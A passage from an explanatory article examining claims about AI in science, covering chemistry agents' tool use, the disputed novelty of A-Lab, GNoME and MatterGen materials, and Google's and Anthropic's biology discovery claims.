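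Some of the gain also comes from training. Yu and colleagues trained several of the tools on SMolInstruct's practice questions, but GPT-4o alone had no such training. LlaSMol, a small language model trained on the same questions, predicted 56% of reaction products and 92% of formulas without any tools. A tool can therefore provide the benefit of training that a developer could have given the model directly.

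The loss on the multiple-choice exam is real but easy to overstate. GPT-4o's drop of 9.5 points was six or seven questions out of 70. Yu and colleagues had also removed questions that every model got right in a preliminary round, which makes any gap look larger than it would on an ordinary exam. When they showed the models five worked examples, GPT-4o's loss shrank to 3.3 points and Claude's loss of 6.7 became a gain of 4.3, so part of the loss looks like the tool-use tax. The agent mostly ran Python or searched the web and rarely used its chemistry tools, so the exam tested the general tools more than the specialised ones.

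Chemistry tools have little to add on exam questions, which language models already answer well. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, the ChemBench paper, tested language models on more than 2,700 questions and found that, on average, the best models outscored the best human chemists in the study.

The original ChemCrow did far worse in the re-test than its successor. With GPT-4o, it scored 43.3% on the multiple-choice exam, barely half what the model scored alone, and found the right starting materials for 8% of reactions. These results probably understate how well Bran and colleagues' 2023 system worked, because their public release contained only 12 of the 18 tools, and some of those had since broken.

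### One question a tool can answer and one it can't

Converting a chemical name into a formula is a clear case of an operation the model lacks. To get DEET's formula from its systematic name, N,N-diethyl-3-methylbenzamide, a model has to work out the structure and count every atom, including hydrogens not listed in the name. ChemToolAgent usually did this in two tool calls. For DEET, the first call would return the structure as a line of text, CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1, and the second would count the atoms and return C₁₂H₁₇NO, leaving the model almost nothing to reason about. Predicting a reaction's product is similar, since the agent sends the ingredients to IBM's prediction program and reports the result.

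Now take an exam question from the re-test. Benzene and chloroform give carbon-13 signals at 128.4 and 77.2 parts per million, and the question asks how far apart these are in frequency on a 600 MHz spectrometer. ChemToolAgent wrote a Python program that subtracted one from the other and multiplied by 600:

(128.4 − 77.2) × 600 = 30,720 Hz, or 30.7 kHz

Python did the arithmetic correctly, but the agent gave it the wrong frequency. By convention, "600 MHz" is the frequency at which the machine detects hydrogen. Carbon-13 responds at about a quarter of that, roughly 151 MHz, so the right answer is 7.73 kHz. The agent needed to notice the "13C" in the question, and a calculator couldn't help with that. The wrong answer was also one of the options, so nothing prompted the agent to check.

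Yu and colleagues reviewed the agent's mistakes with a chemist and sorted them into three types. In reasoning errors like the one above, the model misapplied chemistry, overlooked information or made algebra mistakes. In one case, it correctly calculated that 1 gram of rubidium needs 0.00585 moles of bromine and that 0.0063 moles were available, then concluded that the bromine would run out. In grounding errors, the model called a suitable tool with bad input. It once put "SMILES:" in front of a structure, and two tools in a row rejected it. In tool errors, the tool itself was at fault, as when a web search returned the false claim that silicon has a lower electron affinity than calcium.

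Based on the chemist's analysis, Yu and colleagues recommended specialised tools for tasks like synthesis prediction and concluded that correct reasoning matters more on exam-style questions. This distinction is helpful but has exceptions. Claude did better with Python on the college problems, where arithmetic was more often the obstacle.

### Scaffolds, search and combinations of tools

*Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* (2025), by a group at the University of Jena and its collaborators, compared two common agent scaffolds. In one, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text; in the other, it makes structured calls. The group tested both in four environments (molecular dynamics, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy) using Corral, a framework for running agents in simulated and real laboratories. The choice of scaffold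 mattered surprisingly little. Success depended more on how closely the available tools matched the task, and the scaffold could be a needless burden for a model that already knew the field.

A larger study with Corral, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), covered eight domains and more than 25,000 runs. It attributed 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold. The choice of comparisons favoured a large model effect, because the three models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the two scaffolds were fairly alike. Both scaffolds also had the same tools, so the 1.5% does not measure how much the tools helped.

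In 68% of the runs they analysed, an agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. A tool can't improve an answer if the agent doesn't use its output. This happened most often (82%) in routine computational work, where the agents did well, and less often (60%) in tasks that required testing hypotheses, where they struggled. Ignoring a result seems to do little harm when the agent is following a standard procedure that would have worked anyway.

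A similar comparison has tested elaborate search. *CheMatAgent* (2025) describes an agent with 137 chemistry and materials tools that explores a tree of possible tool calls and uses two other models to judge which branches look promising. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the tree search and the judging models with one model that reasons and calls tools in a single pass, trained on worked examples and then by trial and error. Both groups used the same 200 test questions and the same two base models.

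| Base model | Method | Right tools called | Right values returned | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Tree search | 90.8 | 81.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Single model | 95.8 | 88.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tree search | 92.5 | 85.4 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Single model | 95.9 | 89.7 | 64.0 |

The middle two columns are F1 scores, which penalise missing and unnecessary calls. The single model had higher F1 scores in every comparison, at a fraction of the cost. On final answers, it got about two more questions right with Qwen but about 16 fewer with Llama. The abstract mentions only the Qwen result. The Llama gap is not much larger than chance could produce on 200 questions, but it is too large to support a general claim that search adds nothing.

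It also shows that better tool calls need not produce better answers. The same thing happened on CheMatAgent's easier questions, which need only one call. A version of Llama trained for the task got the right value from its tool 94.5% of the time but gave an acceptable final answer only 69.3% of the time. In at least a quarter of cases, then, it had the right value and still gave an unacceptable answer. A language model graded these answers too, but it could compare them with a reference answer, which requires much less knowledge of chemistry than judging a synthesis unaided.

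Combining tools may do more than choosing between them. In their preprint, Bran and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect ChemCrow to outperform the synthesis planners it relied on, but they expected that combining different tools could improve it. *ChemAmp* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that treats specialist chemistry models as building blocks and uses at most ten examples to find a good way of combining them for each task. The system outperformed specialist models, general language models and other tool-using agents at designing molecules, describing them, and predicting reactions and properties. If that holds up more widely, an agent can be better than its best tool. However, all four tasks are of the kind on which ChemToolAgent already gained the most, so the result doesn't suggest that combining tools would help with exam questions.

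### What a few chosen tasks can support

The original developers have a good defence against much of this criticism. Boiko and colleagues called Coscientist a "proof of concept", and one success is enough to show that something is possible. Before 2023, few people had seen a language model plan a reaction, write the robot's program, fix its own error and produce the compound, and later exam scores do not change that. Bran and colleagues also acknowledged possible bias in their choice of tasks and said that a larger evaluation would be hard to run because it depends on expert graders.

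Readers go wrong when they treat a demonstration as an estimate of how well the agent works in general. ChemCrow's robot made the intended compound in all four reported syntheses, but the developers chose those four, and three of the compounds were catalysts from the same chemical family. Even if the four had been a random sample of similar requests, an agent with a true success rate of only 47% would succeed in all four about one time in twenty.

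More tasks of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty about that kind of task but still give no average for chemistry as a whole. In the re-test, tools added 66 points to GPT-4o's score on predicting reaction products and took away 9.5 on the multiple-choice exam. For a test that mixes the two, with a share *w* of reaction questions,

tool uplift = 66*w* − 9.5(1 − *w*)

The same agent would show a gain of about 58 points on a test where nine out of ten questions were reaction questions, 28 points on an even mix, and no apparent gain if only one in eight were reaction questions. PHREEQC-MCQ-200 is near the end of this scale where tools help most, because it has questions that require a simulator.

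ChemCrow's 14 tasks are good evidence that its tools helped GPT-4 with synthesis problems too unfamiliar to answer from memory. They can't support a claim about chemists' work in general, because the developers picked tasks that suited the tools instead of sampling them from that work. Evidence from sampled tasks is still scarce. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI in catalysis research, describes most studies of language models in that field as proofs of concept with narrow tasks, hand-picked tools and a lot of human supervision. In physics-based simulation, developers still usually report each new agent in isolation, according to *DFT-Agent Bench* (November 2026), a benchmark of more than 200 tasks that compares such agents with a plainly prompted model.

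## Materials discovery: whether the products were new

ChemCrow and Coscientist mostly made compounds that chemists already knew, and their developers did not claim otherwise. In materials science, the main claim is usually that the product is new. In November 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists concluded that none of them was new, and in January 2026 the team corrected its paper. Unlike the chemistry agents, A-Lab uses several specialised programs to make decisions, rather than a general language model. One of those programs learned from the text of published recipes.

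### What counts as a new material

A new inorganic material is a composition and arrangement of atoms that nobody has made before. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but they count as different materials because their atoms are arranged differently.

A new composition is harder to define, because composition can vary continuously in many solids. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride mix to form Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, where *x* can be anything from 0 to 1. A chemist could repeatedly pick values of *x* that nobody has tried and call each result new. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, note that people may disagree about whether *x* = 0.1 and *x* = 0.2 are different materials. They want anyone who claims a new material to explain how it differs from the known ones.

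In a mixture like this, the sodium and potassium atoms share one set of positions at random, which chemists call disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element occupies its own positions. An ordered and a disordered crystal can have the same formula but differ in magnetism, conductivity and catalytic behaviour, so chemists treat them as different materials. Most of the argument over A-Lab is about this difference.

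Even if a calculation suggests that a compound is stable, only an experiment can show that someone has made it. The compound may still turn out to be already known or useless.

### From a calculation to a powder

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how A-Lab works:

1. The team chooses targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals. It took entries missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of known structures, and kept those that calculations put at or very near the lowest possible energy for their composition. It then removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 papers. Of the 432 that remained, 146 looked stable in air, and the team picked those with ingredients at hand.
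2. A program trained on 33,343 published procedures looks for known compounds similar to the target and adapts their ingredients, giving up to five recipes. Another program suggests a temperature.
3. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours and grind the product.
4. An X-ray machine scans the powder for eight minutes.
5. A neural network identifies the compounds in the X-ray pattern, and a fitting program estimates how much of each is present.
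6. If the target makes up less than half of the product, another program uses the failed attempts to propose a better recipe.

The last step worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first four recipes produced glass at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C the reactions stopped at two simpler phosphates, which left almost no energy to drive the final reaction. The program then switched to a combination of iron oxide and phosphate it had not yet tried. This formed a different intermediate that left about ten times as much energy for the final reaction, and the yield reached 75%.

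The A-Lab paper was originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. About 30% of the 353 recipes A-Lab ran produced their target.

### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised problems with the X-ray analysis soon after publication. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others to go through the products one by one. Leeman and colleagues sorted the problems into four kinds and counted them among the 36 products that they took A-Lab's team to have classed as full successes:

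| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fitted model plainly does not match the X-ray pattern | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The product is what the team said, but others had already reported it | 3 |

Many products had more than one problem, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none. The estimate that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds comes from the 24 products in the third row. Leeman and colleagues accepted that A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted, or 5% of the 58 targets. They concluded that it had discovered no new material, because other groups had already reported all three.

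The critique covers 43 products, two more than the original headline figure of 41, because team members made two by hand, one in a hotter furnace and one by grinding and heating the powder again. Leeman and colleagues included both among their 36 full successes. The other seven were partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the product. The headline figure of 41 was therefore 34 full successes and seven partial ones.

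The critique by Leeman and colleagues also has limits. They lacked the raw measurements, so they reconstructed the X-ray patterns from published images, and they did not refit all 43. For many products, they showed that a known compound explains the pattern at least as well as the predicted one, which doesn't prove that the predicted one is absent. But the team claiming a discovery had the burden of proof, and a pattern that fits a known compound equally well can't support that claim.

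### Why order is hard to see

Atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced layers. When X-rays scattered from successive layers line up, the detector records a peak. The peak's angle depends on the spacing between layers, and its height depends on which atoms the layers contain.

Mg₃NiO₄, one of A-Lab's targets, shows what ordering changes. Its atoms form the same cubic pattern as table salt. In the predicted, ordered version, the metal layers alternate: one is half nickel and half magnesium, and the next is all magnesium. At an angle of about 21.1 degrees, waves from neighbouring layers arrive exactly out of step. Identical layers would cancel completely. These layers differ, so part of the wave survives, with a strength of

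*f*(Ni) + *f*(Mg) − 2*f*(Mg) = *f*(Ni) − *f*(Mg)

where *f* is an atom's scattering power, roughly its number of electrons. Nickel has 28 and magnesium 12, so the difference of 16 gives a visible peak. In a disordered crystal, every layer is on average one quarter nickel, the waves cancel, and the peak disappears. The main peaks stay where they were.

With other elements, the peak is nearly invisible even if the crystal is ordered. Peak height grows with the square of the difference in electron count. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so by this rough count their ordering peak would be 256 times weaker than one from nickel and magnesium, which differ by 16. A-Lab's product Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ contains both tin and antimony. Leeman and colleagues found that its predicted pattern was almost identical to that of a disordered compound reported in the 1980s, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow.

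The calculations that supplied the targets have a built-in preference for order. The Materials Project represents every compound with whole atoms in definite positions, so it contains no disordered structures at all. It also computes energies at absolute zero, where entropy counts for nothing. In a furnace, entropy favours disorder. If two metals share a set of positions at random, in proportions *x* and 1 − *x*, the gain in entropy per metal atom is

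*S* = −*k*[*x* ln *x* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*)]

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. For Mg₃NiO₄, *x* is 0.25. At 1,000 °C, this lowers the free energy by about 62 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom once the oxygen is included. In the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues put the energy driving magnesium and nickel oxides to form the ordered compound at only 11 meV per atom. Disorder should therefore win unless random mixing costs more than about 20 meV per atom in bonding energy, which is unlikely, because the two oxides are known to mix in any proportion.

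Poor fitting can then hide the mistake. In Rietveld refinement, the standard method, a program calculates the pattern a proposed structure would give and adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern resembles the measured one. A-Lab's team trained its fitting program on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and rewarded it for reducing the overall mismatch in few steps. A missing small peak barely changes that mismatch, but it can show whether a crystal is ordered. Ordered structures also usually have lower symmetry, so the program has more quantities to adjust and can more easily produce a misleadingly good fit.

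A fit can also be wrong because nobody tried the alternatives. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the team's model left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two leftover ingredients and two known compounds, one of which was the disordered version of the target.

### Two readings of one compound

The team counted Mg₃NiO₄ as a new material made with human help because the ordered compound was not in the ICSD and calculations indicated that it should be stable. The robots' sample had not finished reacting, so people reground and reheated it. The team reported that the X-ray pattern then showed a single pure compound.

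Leeman and colleagues looked for the peak at 21.1 degrees and did not find it. They also noticed that the structure file the team had published was itself disordered, unlike the prediction. The size of the crystal's repeating cube identifies the product more exactly. The cube's edge is 4.214 Å in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 Å in pure nickel oxide, and in mixtures it changes almost in proportion to the nickel content. The team's value was 4.20311 Å, so the share of nickel is

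(4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

The recipe called for 0.25. The team had therefore made the intended composition, but as an ordinary mixture of the two oxides rather than in the intended arrangement. The team's revised supplement cites a 1992 study of the same series of mixtures, including this composition.

A-Lab's robots, working without human help, appear to have made a known compound when they tried to make an ordered version of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂. The ordered version should give a strong X-ray diffraction peak at 17.9 degrees, but A-Lab's sample had no such peak. Its pattern matched a disordered compound of the same composition that another group had reported in 2003.

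### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, answered Palgrave in December 2023. He conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself. He maintained that A-Lab had made the compounds and, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, offered new evidence that they contained the right ingredients. The team also argued that the compounds were new to A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues replied that this made the words "novel materials" in the A-Lab paper's title and abstract highly misleading.

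Szymanski and colleagues published a formal *Author Correction* more than two years after the paper. In it, they say they had meant that the materials were new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the results.

| | Original paper (2023) | Corrected paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by A-Lab | 41 | 36 |
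| Inconclusive | – | 4 |
| Not made by A-Lab | 17 | 17 |
| Made later by hand | 2 | 2 |

The missing target is Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which the team had mistakenly included in its training data. The corrected total of 36 matches Leeman and colleagues' total only by coincidence, because their count included the two handmade compounds and left out the partial successes. The word "novel" in the title has been replaced with "inorganic", but the copy on PubMed Central still has a one-line summary crediting A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

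A-Lab made 36 of its targets according to the correction and three according to the critique. Much of the gap comes from a difference in standards. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success because the calculations cannot represent disorder. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the laboratory produced the composition it was aiming for, but the same standard has to apply to novelty. Counting disordered Mg₃NiO₄ as the target therefore means that the target was already known, because the disordered form was reported in 1992.

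The revised supplement makes it possible to check this across the whole list, because Szymanski and colleagues now cite earlier reports of each target or a close relative:

| | Made or inconclusive | Not made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier report found | 38 | 6 | 44 |
| No earlier report found | 4 | 9 | 13 |

The first column includes the two handmade compounds. A-Lab's team made, or may have made, 86% of the targets when someone had already made the same compound or a similar one, compared with 31% when no one had. The samples are small, and some of the cited reports concern only loosely related compounds. Even so, the corrected success rate of 63% probably overstates how well A-Lab would do with compounds that nobody has made in any form.

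The four without a precedent are the best remaining candidates for new materials, although Leeman and colleagues had judged the original evidence for all four weak. They called the fits for two of them meaningless and said the fit for a third was too poor to count as evidence. The fourth, CaNi(PO₃)₄, should have almost the same diffraction pattern as a known compound without calcium. CaFe₂P₂O₉, the one product they found no fault with, may also have been unreported when A-Lab's team made it, because mineralogists described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after the team had submitted its paper.

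A-Lab still works as an automated laboratory. Over a year and a half, it processed 2,455 samples, with an average fault rate of about 3.9%. Leeman and colleagues themselves called it impressive that robots could take over the labour and software could propose sensible recipes. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not part of the dispute, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved high-level publication, but that a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the laboratory had made.

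### GNoME: 380,000 crystals on paper

A-Lab's team checked its targets against predictions from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system. Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI* describes GNoME as a deep-learning tool that the company trained on Materials Project data and used to filter candidate crystals. DeepMind announced about 380,000 crystals that it predicted to be stable. The Stack's *Scant evidence* reports that the company called the work "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". The predictions did not involve synthesizing the crystals.

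Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found "scant evidence" of compounds in the list that were at once credible, new and useful. They picked ten of the 384,870 entries at random and traced each to a known type of structure. Many entries looked new only because the calculation had put nearly interchangeable elements in separate positions. For example, TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ contains three rare-earth metals that would almost certainly mix at random in a real crystal. Counted as one element, R, they give the formula R₃Co, a type of compound known since the 1960s.

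The same mistake affects the statistics of the whole list. Artificial ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, covering about 34% of entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one type without a centre of symmetry is among the 24 most common in known crystals, and it accounts for about 1% of them. This comparison is stronger evidence than the ten examples because it uses every entry. Another problem is that nearly 42,000 entries, or 11%, contain highly radioactive elements, many of which are available only in tiny amounts.

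DeepMind replied, according to 404 Media's *Google says it discovered millions of new materials with AI*, that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design, and that other scientists had independently made some of the predicted crystals. The first point is fair, because a familiar structure with different elements can be a new compound, as long as the elements aren't near-duplicates of the ones they replace. The independent syntheses are good evidence that GNoME can identify compounds that exist. Cheetham and Seshadri agreed that the predicted compositions were credible overall and that the approach was sound. They also expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, though they had not found any. A sample of ten can't rule them out, since even if a quarter of the list had entirely new types of structure, a random ten would miss them all about 6% of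 the time.

Far fewer crystals have been confirmed. According to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, a 2025 project led from Singapore produced two new crystals by applying machine learning to ternary oxides, which are compounds of oxygen with two other elements.

### MatterGen's showcase compound

MatterGen, which Microsoft presented in January 2025, generates crystal structures to match properties a user specifies. To show that it worked, the developers made one of its predictions, TaCr₂O₆, in the laboratory. They acknowledged that the product was disordered but presented it as a new compound.

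Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identified MatterGen's predicted compound as a version of a tantalum chromium oxide first reported in 1971. The known compound has equal amounts of the two metals, while MatterGen's prediction has twice as much chromium as tantalum. The known compound was in the reference list that the developers used to check for novelty, and the training data contained three ordered versions of it.

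The exact composition that MatterGen predicted seems to be unreported, so it differs from the known compound. But chemists already knew that the two metals form a continuous series of mixtures with this structure, and the predicted composition belongs to that series. Juelsholt would count such a composition as a discovery if it opened up an unexplored region or had especially good properties.

Juelsholt also disputes that the developers made the composition they had predicted. Their fit assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and affects the estimated mix of elements. With realistic vibrations, Juelsholt got 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, compared with the intended 33% and 67%. Juelsholt also estimated that the sample contained about 10% leftover chromium oxide, while the developers had reported 2%. Juelsholt acknowledges that these figures could be wrong too,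 because they depend on a correction for an X-ray instrument that the developers did not describe. Juelsholt did not contact the developers before publishing, so the paper includes no reply from them.

The compound could still have been useful. MatterGen's developers were looking for a very hard material, and they measured a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound. More generally, widely used simulations and AI tools often make significant errors when predicting the properties of high-performance materials, according to the Fritz Haber Institute's *New International Study Uncovers Major Limitations in AI-Driven Materials Discovery* (2025).

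Juelsholt checked MatterGen's other public predictions and found no more known compounds, apart from some iron-based oxides that the developers had already said were probably disordered in reality. The showcase was therefore unrepresentative of the other predictions, though for most of them nobody has yet shown that the compound can be made.

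## Biology and mathematics: whether the answer was already in the record

Biology and mathematics have no catalogue of known ideas like the catalogue of known structures that a chemist can use to check whether a crystal is new. An answer may already be in a forgotten paper, in two papers that nobody has read together, or in a doctoral student's unpublished thesis. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each publicized an AI result whose novelty depended on where the answer was before the AI produced it.

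### Four ways to reach a correct answer

| What the system did | What existed beforehand | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved a published answer | A document that states the answer | The document, and a record showing that it reached the system |
| Combined published pieces | Documents that state the parts but not the conclusion | A dated source for each part, and no earlier source for the whole |
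| Independently repeated unpublished work | Someone's private result | A dated draft or notebook, and a record of inputs showing that the result never reached the system |
| Found something unknown | Nothing | A thorough search that turns up no earlier version |

Documents can establish the first three cases, but the fourth can only become more plausible as people look for an earlier version and fail to find one.

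A literature cutoff date makes it easier to rule out retrieval. If a model's training data end in June and it can search only pages from before then, it can't have read a paper that first appeared in September. Researchers can also test a system against a result they haven't published, but that test fails if the result has leaked to the system through a private channel, such as a chat.

An answer can fall under both the second and third cases, because one concerns what the public record contained and the other concerns what somebody knew privately. Google's best-known example falls under both.

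### How the AI co-scientist picks a hypothesis

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. The system, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, describe, runs on the company's Gemini 2.0 model and has no connection with Coscientist, the chemistry agent. A scientist types in a research goal, and several agents with different instructions work on it in a loop:

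1. The Generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by writing out debates between imaginary scientists.
2. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis as a journal's referee would, including for novelty.
3. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time.
4. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps the system spot near-duplicates.
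5. The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or rewrites the strongest hypotheses and sends them back into the tournament.
6. The Meta-review agent collects the criticisms that keep recurring and passes them on to the other agents.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

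A hypothesis rated 1,200 should therefore beat one rated 1,400 about 24% of the time. If it wins, its rating rises more than it would after beating an equally rated hypothesis.

A high rating means that the model tends to pick the hypothesis as the winner in arguments. Google's team checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, and found that higher-rated answers were more often right. That supports using the ratings as a guide to correctness, but not to novelty, since a hypothesis that restates a well-supported finding should win many arguments. The system guards against this with a novelty review, which depends on the Reflection agent finding the relevant paper.

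### The phage tails

The result that drew the most attention concerns pieces of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands). They spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage particle has a shell full of DNA and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs got into several species when a given tail usually fits only a few hosts. Their experiments showed that cf-PICIs make their own shells and can attach them to tails from different phages, which gets the DNA into different species.

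Before publishing, the group put the question to the co-scientist. In about two days it produced its top-ranked hypothesis, that cf-PICIs interact with various phage tails to expand their host range. The BBC reported that AI had solved in two days a problem that took scientists years, and other outlets described a decade of work. Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said no.

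On that account, the system independently repeated unpublished work. Gottweis and colleagues call it a "parallel in silico discovery" and say that the group had not made its findings public when it asked the system the question.

Michael Le Page reported in New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) that the system had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's own group. The paper's title, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, contains a good part of the answer. Penadés told Le Page, "Everything was already published, but in different bits." He credited the system with putting the bits together.

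Reaching the answer still took a further step. In 2023 the group thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later learned that the shells can pick up loose tails outside the cell. Le Page suggested that the system may have reached the answer because it missed the apparent restriction that had held the researchers back. If so, the result was partly luck, as some human discoveries have been.

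So the system combined published findings and reached a conclusion that one group already held privately. Rerunning it without the 2023 paper would show how much the result depended on that paper. It would also help if someone who didn't know the answer wrote the question. Penadés's group knew which puzzle had a neat solution and which background mattered, and working that out can be a large part of a research project.

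The comparison between two days and a decade is also misleading because the group's years of work included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true, while the co-scientist produced only the hypothesis. Penadés still thought that having it at the start would have saved years. He also said the system had offered four other hypotheses, including one that had never occurred to his group and that they had begun to work on. If that hypothesis is confirmed, it will be better evidence of the system's originality than the one that matched the group's own. The journal *Cell* published both the group's experiments and its comparison with the AI in 2025.

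### Known drugs for leukaemia and liver disease

Gottweis and colleagues also reported drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Drug repurposing starts with an existing drug, so the novelty lies in linking it to a disease. One candidate, the melanoma drug binimetinib, stopped leukaemia cells from growing in the laboratory at concentrations that patients can tolerate. But a clinical trial had already tested binimetinib in people with leukaemia, so the link was in the record. KIRA6, an experimental compound that blocks a stress response in cells, is a better candidate for a new link. The team knew of no earlier laboratory evidence for using it against this leukaemia, and it worked on several lines of leukaemia cells. KIRA6 is a reasonable lead but not yet a treatment, since many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients.

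The co-scientist proposed treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, by targeting proteins that control which genes are active. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University tested drugs against these targets on organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Gottweis and colleagues presented the targets as new. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told Le Page that the drugs were all well-established antifibrotics and there was nothing new in the result.

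Peltz replied that two of the system's three drugs had shown promise, while neither of his own two picks had, even though his had more published evidence behind them. He was defending the system's judgement rather than its novelty. The evidence is also statistically weak, because if two of the five drugs work, three picked at random would include both 30% of the time.

Peltz's group published the liver work in *Advanced Science* in 2025 as *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. Drug repurposing is a more modest description than the discovery of new targets. The system seems to have chosen well among drugs that the literature already pointed towards, and for a doctor looking for a treatment, a good choice among known drugs may be more useful than an original one.

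### Anthropic's 950 agents

The co-scientist's matching hypothesis came with a known list of inputs and a known unpublished result, but the next big dispute had neither. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing tool, is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA.

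About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours working on a database of genetic sequences, looking at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

Anthropic's announcement was about one of the 20, which it calls ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of a reverse transcriptase from jumbo phages (unusually large ones), a partner gene next to it, and a long row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed the finding was new because Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene.

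In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they thought agents would help. An ordinary search program sorts sequences by features that someone chose in advance, so it misses other oddities. A human expert can spot these but can't read billions of sequences. The transcripts show that Claude found ART by looking directly at the DNA and recognising that the repeats were unusual. Yoon and colleagues traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

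The transcripts are good evidence that an agent noticed the pattern in the data during the search, but weaker evidence about whether anything in its training had made it more likely to look there.

How much people contributed depends on which part of the work one counts. Anthropic said that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), partly reconciles these accounts by dividing the project into two phases. The search ran without human intervention and ended with the written reports. The human authors then directed the analysis, while Claude wrote and ran the code. "Autonomous" therefore fairly describes the search but not the whole study. Ilya Finkelstein,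 a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

### Mestre's unpublished work

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. He told the New York Times that they had studied the enzymes for four years, and told CNN that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding". The team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" but published nothing. They had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

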